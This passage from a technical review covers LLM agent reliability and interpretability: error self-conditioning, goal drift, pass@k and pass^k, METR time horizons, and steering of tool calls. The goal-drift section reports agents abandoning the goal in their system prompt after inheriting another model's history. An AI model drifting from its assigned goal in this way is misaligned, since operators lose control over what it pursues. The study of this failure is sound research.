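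The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at step 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as they increased the share of wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

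Larger models stayed more accurate over long runs, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at step 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

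Qwen3 models in thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at step 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task more than a likely continuation. Another is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier steps, so the model approached each step afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first but used up the context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.

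Showing the model only its most recent steps did help. Deleting older text removes mistakes, but it also removes useful state. The model loses almost nothing in the adding task, where the latest total is the only state it needs, but a customer-service agent may lose the reason for its last three actions. This could explain why MiniMax found that its M2 model scored lower when the harness deleted old reasoning.

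The adding task also lacks feedback, such as the failing test that revealed the shop agent's mistake, so the experiment shows what happens when errors stay in the context uncorrected. For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20 per cent of those in GAIA, 33 per cent in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because all of these runs had failed, and an agent given a task that is too hard for it will make repeated mistakes whether or not the earlier ones influence it.

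### Inherited goal drift

Agents can also pick up a wrong goal from the history in their context, including a history that another model wrote. In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) told the agent to maximise profit. Messages during the run pressed it to favour companies with low emissions instead. At each step $t$, the score for drift was

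$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the opposing one, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. A score of 0 means that all the money follows the assigned goal, and 1 means that all of it follows the other.

The older GPT-4o-mini drifted under this pressure. The newer models, which included GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no drift or almost none over all 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude mostly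 identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

In a harder version, the instructions were to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then pursue profit. GPT-4o-mini ran those 32 steps and the first 10 after the switch, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within the next 10 steps.

Some of what the score counts as drift may reflect leftover investments more than goals. In this version, most models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues treat this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use the whole budget, including what it already held. When they left that requirement out of the prompt in the first takeover test, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully. This suggests that its behaviour was influenced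 by uncertainty about the task as well as by the history.

In a different test, each model continued from its own earlier actions, so another model's habits could not affect the result. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude in most runs when it could reason first. Reasoning also helped in the adding task, but the takeover results show that it does not fully protect against this kind of error.

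The effect also depends on the environment. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to go by medical need. Among the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. One possible reason is that an agent can reorder the whole queue in a single action, whereas a portfolio takes more work to undo. The emergency room tests used 5 random variations, and the investment tests used 10. The first takeover test relied on a single GPT-4o-mini run, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with a different inherited history.

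### Success rates, pass@k and pass^k

The most common score for an agent is the share of runs that end in success. A run that went smoothly and one that recovered from five mistakes score the same, and a run that failed at the last step scores zero. Because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, an average may also not show how consistent the agent is.

Two other scores use repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For a task that an agent solves with probability $p$, with independent runs,

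$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

At $p = 0.8$ and $k = 4$, these come to 99.8 per cent and 41 per cent. The first measure suits a programmer who can try four patches and keep the one that passes the tests, while the second suits a company whose agent must handle the same kind of refund correctly every time. A high pass@k has little practical value if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

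Neither can be worked out from a benchmark's average. The table compares two imaginary agents that each succeed in 80 per cent of their runs.

| Agent | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task in 80% of attempts | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never solves the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Real agents fall between the two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a broader count from METR's data, in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure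 would be about 60 per cent. Raising an overall average to the fourth power would therefore make these agents look less consistent than they are.

Evaluators have to calculate the score for each task and then average across tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of those runs, and 5 of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 33 per cent. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 48 per cent. With so few runs, this second method gives estimates that are too high on average.

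Both scores still depend only on how runs ended. Four successful runs might have taken four different routes, and one of them might have included a mistake that happened to do no harm.

### Time horizons

METR reports a score in units of human working time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on each task and usually averages their successful attempts, using expert estimates where it has no reliable times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the probability of success $P$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:

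$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is zero when $P$ is one half, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, it was 59 minutes, and the horizon for 80 per cent success was 15 minutes.

By November 2026, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had warned in May that its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so they could not have supported that figure.

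A 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works unattended for 27 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. So the horizon can't be converted into a number of steps or used directly in the compounding formula.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) measures tasks in minutes of human working time instead of steps, and assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. The chance of success then halves each time the task grows by the agent's 50 per cent horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a day's work would have a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' worth. The model also predicts that the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99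 per cent horizon about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours would therefore be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. People fit the pattern less well. Their success rate was about 50 per cent at an hour and a half, which would imply about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but the actual rate at 12 hours was still above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different ability.

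In 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate for AI agents too and concluded that their chance of failure per minute declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the horizon curve can't support that conclusion. Half of all tasks might be easy, with a 90 per cent chance of success for each hour of human work, and half hard, with a 10 per cent chance. The average success rate would then be 50 per cent for one-hour tasks and 41 per cent (the average of 81 and 1) for two-hour tasks. The second hour would look much safer than the first, although the failure rate within each task is constant. The same curve could even come from tasks on which the agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on.

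Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. If an agent fails a given task of length $t$ at a constant rate $\lambda$, it succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Four runs all succeed with probability $e^{-4\lambda t}$, which is also the probability of succeeding once on a task four times as long. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the horizon for a single success. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's second conclusion.

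One of those assumptions is that the start of a long task is no harder than the same work done as a short task. Zhao tested this by giving two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and comparing their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those first steps was lower in the longer version. The longer lists that the model had to consult seemed to contribute most to the drop, even though they added only 144 tokens for one of the models. This means that $p$ in the compounding formula can depend on $n$ from the first step, and that METR's results can't distinguish an agent that gets worse during a run from one that does worse on long tasks from the start.

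Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

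The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) reported that when it changed its task suite in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although the models had not changed.

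### The harness as part of the score

All these scores describe a model together with its harness. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, verified in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). MiniMax's M2 showed a similar gap on customer-service tasks when its harness dropped old reasoning.

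A standard harness makes the comparison between models more controlled, but it may suit some models better than others. An adapted harness comes closer to showing what a model can do, but some of the improvement comes from the engineers' work. METR adapts the harness to a limited extent. Before the main test, it tries each model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a harness and fixes obvious problems. Its time horizons therefore compare models in the setups METR found for them, and a better harness could later raise a model's time horizon without any change to the model.

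The choice of harness also affects studies of a model's internals. If a probe is trained on runs from one harness and tested on runs from another, the contexts may be quite different, even with the same weights and task.

### Predicting agent scores from single-turn scores

The compounding formula suggests one reason why single-turn scores may predict agent performance poorly. A test of 100 independent questions will often give full marks both to a model that is right 99 per cent of the time and to one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, although the second could manage runs ten times as long. In a test by Sinha and colleagues, most models were almost perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for much longer. The test is narrow, so it shows that such gaps can occur but not how common they are.

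A longer test would measure $p$ more precisely, but the result would still apply only to steps with clean, short prompts. An agent takes most of its steps with a long context that may contain its own mistakes, and Zhao's experiments suggest that even the first step can be harder when the task is longer.

High scores on existing benchmarks also do not guarantee good work on realistic tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Because the test compared the models with a fixed standard, the index might still have ranked the six correctly.

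Menon and colleagues compared a simple test of obedience with behaviour later in a run. They gave models a profit goal in the system prompt, immediately contradicted it in a user message, and checked which goal the models followed over 10 steps. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and they also resisted drift. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, but was among the models most prone to drift when given GPT-4o-mini's history. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user instead, but resisted drift better than Qwen in several of the longer tests. The comparison is informal because it covers so few models, but choosing an agent by the short test would have put Qwen ahead of Gemini.

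## How the choice of a tool is represented inside the model

When a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking, the model has to decide whether to call a tool or reply in words, which tool to call, and what arguments to give it (the values the tool needs, such as the booking number). In many models, a tool call opens with a special marker, followed by the tool's name and then the arguments. The probability of a particular call in a context $c$ is therefore

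$$P(\text{marker} \mid c) \times P(\text{name} \mid c, \text{marker}) \times P(\text{arguments} \mid c, \text{marker}, \text{name})$$

This makes tool calls convenient to study, because the model expresses the first decision in a single token and the second in a few. But most experiments cover one such decision at a time, whereas an agent makes many in a row, and each one changes what it reads next.

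### Whether to call a tool

Changing a single verb in a request can make a model answer in text instead of calling a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B programming tasks and a tool for writing files. They wrote the requests in pairs that were identical except for the opening verb, as activation patching requires. The model opened a tool call when the verb was one like "write" or "save", and answered in text when it was one like "discuss" or "explore". The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect, and used 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

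Copying the residual stream at the last prompt token from the "write" version into the "discuss" version, at layer 24 of 36, made the model open a call in every test pair. Gong and colleagues then averaged the difference between the two versions at that point to get what they call the tool-call vector:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{write}} - h_i^{\text{discuss}}\right)$$

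Adding it to the "discuss" prompts always produced a call, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts always prevented one.

A probe could tell the two kinds of request apart from layer 1, with an AUC above 0.9, as expected, because the verb is in the prompt. But when Gong and colleagues fitted a vector at layer 22 and subtracted it there, 45.7 per cent of the calls remained. Layer 24 was the first they tested that gave full control in both directions, so the probe's success at early layers is weak evidence of where the model settles the decision.

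One might expect "write" to switch calling on. Gong and colleagues argue that the model is already inclined to call and that "discuss" holds it back. They removed parts of the standing instructions and measured the average probability of a call, using neutral verbs such as "handle" for comparison:

| Instructions in the prompt | Neutral verb | "Discuss" and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool list and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
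| Role and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Role and tool list | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template, which shows the model how to write a call, creates the inclination to call a tool almost by itself. The tool list makes the model more sensitive to the wording of the request. The model also needs a relevant task, since greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls.

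The restraint forms mostly in the MLPs of layers 20 to 23. Gong and colleagues examined these with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that expresses an MLP's contribution to the residual stream as a sum of features. Features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the versions as features more active on "write" prompts. One of the "discuss" features is associated with words such as "none" and "nothing". Switching off the five strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360, raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent. When random suppressing features from the same layers were switched off instead, the rate was 2.5 per cent.

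These features therefore hold calls back, but suppression by the MLPs doesn't explain everything. When Gong and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs in those four layers on the "discuss" prompts with those from the paired "write" prompts, the call rate rose to 95 per cent. If MLP suppression were the full explanation, the opposite swap should have stopped most calls on the "write" prompts, but the model still made calls 93 per cent of the time. Attention, which supplies about a fifth of the difference in these layers, may be part of the reason.

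The features seem to react to whether the available tool can do what the user wants, not simply to particular verbs. Requests to "review" code led to a call in 4 per cent of cases when the tool wrote files, and in every case when the tool submitted reviews.

In the later layers, three attention heads and some MLP features turn the decision into the marker that opens a call. Copying the "write" value of one such feature into the "discuss" prompts raised the call rate to 37 per cent, against 6.5 per cent for a control feature. Gong and colleagues found that suppressing contributions also outweighed promoting ones in six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families. Other researchers have achieved similar control with different methods. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* reports vectors that raise or lower tool use in five open models, and *Tunable Tool-Call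 Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a single direction that smoothly adjusts the call rate.

### Predicting missed and needless calls

Being able to control a tool call does not show whether the call was needed. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor meant to predict, before the agent acts, whether a step needs a tool. Their data came from Nemotron, a collection of multi-step tool-use runs published by NVIDIA, in which the reference action at each step shows whether a tool was required. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before each step, converted them into SAE features at several layers, and trained a linear probe on a selection of those features. The table shows the probe's accuracy on unseen steps. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

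| Method | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on SAE features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Probe on raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Always giving the commoner answer | 51.5% | 50.9% |

Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy of the SAE probe because it lets an auditor see which features led to a warning. For GPT-OSS, the most influential features had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". These labels describe the subject of a conversation more than a decision to use a tool. A classifier that reads only the text might do as well as the probe, but Tatsat and Shater did not test one.

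On held-out runs, GPT-OSS missed 34.2 per cent of the calls it should have made and made a needless call at 7.7 per cent of the steps that required none. The SAE probe flagged about 258 of the 343 missed calls. In the main test, however, the probe wrongly predicted a tool call at 23 per cent of the steps that required none. If that rate applied here, it would have raised roughly 200 false alarms about missing calls. GPT-OSS's step accuracy was 78.6 per cent, higher than the probe's, so a warning from the probe may justify rechecking the step but not correcting it automatically.

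Tatsat and Shater also applied the probes, without retraining them, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls. The probe for GPT-OSS agreed with the reference answers at 87.7 per cent of steps and the one for Gemma at 77.7 per cent. But the published error rates imply that about 88 per cent of these steps required a tool, so a monitor that always predicted a call would have done as well as the first probe and better than the second. Another probe rated the risk of each call as low, medium or high. It was right for 90.3 per cent of GPT-OSS calls on the Nemotron data, but 89 per cent of calls there were low-risk, so always predicting low risk would have done almost as well.

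To check which features mattered, Tatsat and Shater set the ten most important features for GPT-OSS to zero, which changed the probe's answer in 4 of 10 cases. This intervention changed only the probe's input. They acknowledge that it does not show that the model uses those features when it decides whether to call a tool.

### Which tool to call

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied the choice between tools in 12 instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each tool, they took two or three requests that should lead to it, recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token, and averaged the results. For a tool $i$ with $n$ example requests, this gives the tool vector

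$$\bar h_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_i^{(j)}$$

To read which tool a new request needs, they looked for the tool vector that pointed in the most similar direction to the model's activation. To steer the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added the difference between the two vectors:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a)$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 0.7 in most tests. They made this change once, before the model wrote anything.

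The main test used a fixed list of 15 invented tools, such as one for setting alarms and one for sending emails, which gives 210 ordered pairs. Steering at the last layer made the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters write the full name of the target tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs, compared with 0 to 1 per cent without steering. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three of the 210 pairs in the three models that Wu and colleagues examined most closely. Results in smaller models ranged from no effect in the smallest to 69 per cent in Qwen 3 1.7B.

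An earlier version of the abstract gave 83 to 100 per cent for the larger models. Much of the difference comes from scoring, because the older count accepted answers that began correctly but named the wrong tool, and four of the tools have names that start with "get". Steering at the last layer can affect only the first token, so it can't switch the model from the weather tool to the news tool if both names start with "get".

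There is good evidence that steering vectors in the middle layers influence the choice of tool before the model starts to prepare the tool's name. Wu and colleagues compared the steering vector with a direction that only raises the score of the target's first token. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, the steering vector switched 92 pairs and the other direction switched 2. Removing the part of the steering vector that raises the scores of tool names made little difference in the middle layers but almost eliminated the effect at the last layer. At the last layer, steering seems only to make the target's name more likely, since forcing the first token of the name worked better than steering in all three models.

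### Reading the tool from the activations

Reading the right tool from a model's activations is weaker evidence, because the request itself often reveals which tool it needs. In base models, which have had no instruction tuning, the closest tool vector identified the correct tool for 61 to 82 per cent of BFCL requests, although the models named it for only 2 to 10 per cent. The earlier abstract concluded that base models already represent the right tool internally before they can name it. But a small text encoder that saw only the request scored 81 per cent, so the activations may reflect only the meaning of the request, not a choice of tool.

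Training must still turn that information into working calls. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) studies what reinforcement learning changes in Qwen2.5-3B. It uses a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can compare two models, and finds a small set of features specific to reinforcement learning that mediate tool calling.

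A better test of whether activations reflect a choice keeps the request the same and changes the model's answer. Wu and colleagues did this by shuffling the list of tools in MetaTool, a benchmark that offers ten similar tools per request. When the order changed Gemma 3 4B's answer, the model's activations matched the answer it gave under the same order 172 times and the answer it gave under the other order 75 times. For Qwen 3 4B the two counts were equal, and for Llama 3.1 8B the difference was too small to meet a criterion fixed in advance. In this test, only Gemma's activations clearly contained information about the model's choice beyond what was in the request.

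Wu and colleagues also trained probes on multi-turn conversations from the airline part of τ-bench, where all 14 tools concern the same subject. Just before the model wrote a tool's name, the probe's top prediction was correct for 61 to 89 per cent of calls across five models. Always predicting the most frequent tool would have been correct for 22 to 38 per cent. Probes trained under one set of anonymous tool names worked about as well under another set, so their accuracy did not depend only on the names.

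In the airline test, the probes covered only the 5 to 9 tools that a model had called at least ten times, and the test sets contained only 24 to 59 calls. Even when the tools share a subject, the text can reveal which one comes next, since a customer who writes "please cancel my flight" has more or less named the tool. Wu and colleagues report no text-only comparison for this test. That comparison matters because, in Sun and Kazakov's study of links between calls, position and tool names alone explained most of the probe's success.

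On BFCL, the tool vectors helped little in predicting which calls would be wrong. Errors were more common when a request was almost equally close to two tool vectors, and this measure predicted them with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.79. But nearly all the errors occurred on tool lists where at least two tools had example requests to build vectors from, and knowing only whether a list had this property gave an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the measure's AUC was 0.51 to 0.63, not much better than guessing.

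### Which arguments to use

Less is known about the arguments the model passes to a tool. When steering changed the tool in Gemma 3 4B from a translator to a music player, the arguments changed to fit, and the request "Translate hello to French" produced a call to play a song named "hello". But writing the new tool's name into the prompt, without steering, led to similar changes. The model may therefore choose the arguments after reading the name, so the experiment doesn't show that the tool vectors contain any information about the arguments.

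Wu and colleagues also tried to change an argument from "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the same tool. All 30 attempts failed. They made the change at the last prompt token, before the tool's name, and did not try it where the model writes the city. An argument can be almost any text, so there is no fixed list of options to build vectors for. Duan, Jiang and colleagues found in *MemTR* that uncertainty in the late layers is concentrated more on tool names and argument values than on the fixed parts of a call's format. This suggests where to look for errors in arguments, but does not show how the model selects a value.

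### From a single call to a whole run

The results on steering between tools come almost entirely from single prompts with a fixed list of tools. In the earlier abstract, Wu and colleagues wrote that "the same intervention is less stable" in multi-turn loops, where it gained or lost up to 30 percentage points with no consistent direction. In the current version, they show that this experiment did not steer the models at all.

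Instead, the software compared the tool that the model had chosen at each call with the tool whose vector was closest. If they differed, it substituted the closest tool, unless a check showed that the call would not fit the new tool's format. Five models attempted the same 20 airline tasks once with this substitution and once without it:

| Model | Change in percentage points | Tasks completed with own choices | Tasks completed with substitution |
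|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −30 | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | −10 | 10 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −5 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +5 | 10 | 11 |

No single model's change is statistically significant. If each task had a 50% chance of success, two sets of 20 attempts would often differ by two or three successes by chance. But four of the five models did worse, and total successes fell from 45 to 33, so the results suggest harm more than chance.

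A simple explanation for such harm, which doesn't depend on long runs, is that the closest tool vector is right less often than the model's own choice. On BFCL, three instruction-tuned models named the right tool for 90 to 95 per cent of requests, while the closest vector was the right one for 53 to 74 per cent. When Wu and colleagues replaced only the tenth of calls where the vectors gave the least certain result, they corrected one of Gemma 3 4B's calls and made 19 correct ones wrong. In a run, these errors can occur at every call, so they compound.

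Wu and colleagues came closest to steering an agent when they used stored τ-bench conversations. They stopped each conversation at one tool call, added a steering vector, and let the model write the call. The table compares the share of these calls that switched to the target tool with their single-prompt results. The second row averages the airline and retail tests.

| Setting | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
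|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, 15 invented tools | 56% | 71% | 60% |
| Single prompt, τ-bench tools | 35% | 58% | 57% |
| One call in a stored conversation | 32% | 43% | 31% |
| Fourth call or later in a stored conversation | 29% | 40% | 30% |

Random vectors switched at most 2 of the 1,138 calls, so steering still has an effect within a conversation. The comparison between rows is rough because they use different requests and pairs of tools. Most of the drop appears as soon as the tools are real for Gemma, but only in the conversations for Llama. The last two rows are nearly the same, so the number of earlier calls seems to matter little.

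Gong and colleagues ran a similar test of the decision whether to call a tool at all. They used conversations from τ²-bench with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the tool-call vector from Qwen3-8B stopped 36.7 per cent of calls, whereas it stopped all of them in the programming prompts. Adding the vector produced a call in 70 per cent of the cases where the model would have replied in text. Across seven models, subtraction stopped 36.7 to 97 per cent of calls, and addition produced a call in 7.5 to 92 per cent of cases.

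A lower switch rate doesn't necessarily mean the vector affects the activations less. Adding it raised the score of the call marker by an average of 19.4 in the conversations and 7.4 in the programming prompts, but it changed fewer decisions in the conversations. The model may have been further from making a call there to begin with. *ASA* (2026) points to the same all-or-nothing property, where a small shift can decide whether a call happens even if the model's underlying intention stays the same.

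These experiments do not separate several possible causes. Gong and colleagues' programming prompts differed from their conversations in context length, number of tools and kind of task all at once. Wu and colleagues varied the number of tools separately. With a single prompt, the share of full-name switches in three models fell from 63–75 per cent with 15 tools to 20–25 per cent with 150. Wu and colleagues did not vary conversation length on its own.

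Both tests also stop after one decision, so they can't show what happens next. An agent steered towards the wrong tool may read an unexpected result and return to its original plan, which is still in its context. It may also have made a change it can't reverse, or invented arguments that the tool rejects. Wu and colleagues suggest that replacing a call could disrupt the model's plan, but they haven't tested this.

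One way to test this is to steer a single call in each of several live runs and compare their success rate with that of runs in which the harness inserts the same call without steering. Similar rates would suggest that any harm comes from the call itself. If the steered runs did worse, the added vector would be the more likely cause, perhaps because its effects remain in the cached activations that later tokens attend to.

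## Whether a model uses more of its layers as a run goes on

Researchers fit probes and steering vectors at particular layers. Gong and colleagues gained full control over tool calls in Qwen3-8B only from layer 24 of 36. If a model moved its work to deeper layers during a run, a probe fitted on early steps could be at the wrong depth for later ones. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, report that this shift happens and contrast it with earlier work on single prompts, in which later layers seemed to do surprisingly little.

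### Later layers on single prompts

Deeper models tend to score higher on benchmarks. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether the extra layers allow more complex computations or only divide the same work into smaller steps. They ran most of their experiments on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

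In the first half of the network, each layer's contribution was large relative to the residual stream it was added to. The contributions dropped sharply after the middle and grew again only in the last few layers. From about the middle onward, the logit lens (which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last) gave predictions much closer to the model's final prediction.

Csordás and colleagues tested what the later layers affect by skipping one layer at a time, leaving the residual stream unchanged. In one version, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later tokens, apart from a few at the very top, but they still mattered for the prediction at the current token. The second half therefore seems mostly to refine next-token probabilities and to compute little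 that later tokens reuse. An agent's later steps read its earlier ones through attention, so on this evidence they would rely mainly on what the first half computed.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) supports this view. It concludes that most layers act like repeated estimates whose errors average out, and that the part of a model's loss that depends on depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

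Qwen3-32B doesn't fit the pattern. Its early layers seemed to make little use of each other's results from earlier tokens, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40. Cui and Luo also study Qwen3 models, so Llama may not be a suitable baseline for their results.

### Depth and difficulty

Cui and Luo attribute the shift to the growing complexity of the agent's task. On single prompts, the evidence that harder problems use more layers is mixed. Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

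$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect on later tokens of skipping layer $\ell$. A model that relied more on its later layers would have a higher score. With 20 questions at each level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems, or with the number of facts that the model had to combine to answer a question.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, also found no clear rise in how many of their layers models use. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained to write long reasoning, on tasks ranging from everyday sentence completion to competition mathematics. Neither the long-reasoning training nor the harder tasks made the models use more of their layers.

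Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that averaging over many tokens had hidden a difference. They generated short family stories that end just before a one-word answer, such as "daughter", which the model can reach only by combining a chain of 2 to 10 family relations. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens's accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Activation patching also suggested that models generally used more layers to move information between words when the chain was longer. The evidence was clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, and clearest when training could change every weight, which destroyed the models' general language ability.

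Each extra relation also adds a sentence, and the stories contain no irrelevant text to even out their lengths. So this test can't fully separate difficulty from length either. An agent's context also usually grows by far more than a few sentences.

### Skipping layers in recorded runs

Cui and Luo used MiniMax to generate complete runs on research questions, coding problems and questions about tables. They then fed the recorded text to Qwen3, GLM-4.5-Air and MiniMax-M2 and examined their activations.

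Their main example follows Qwen3-30B-Thinking through four steps of one coding run. For each pair of layers, they measured how much the later one depends on the earlier one. Let $c_\ell$ be the contribution of layer $\ell$ at step $t$, and $\tilde c_\ell$ its contribution when the model skips an earlier layer $s$ from token position $p$ onwards. The Future Effect is

$$E_t(s,\ell) = \max_p \frac{\lVert c_\ell - \tilde c_\ell \rVert}{\lVert c_\ell \rVert}$$

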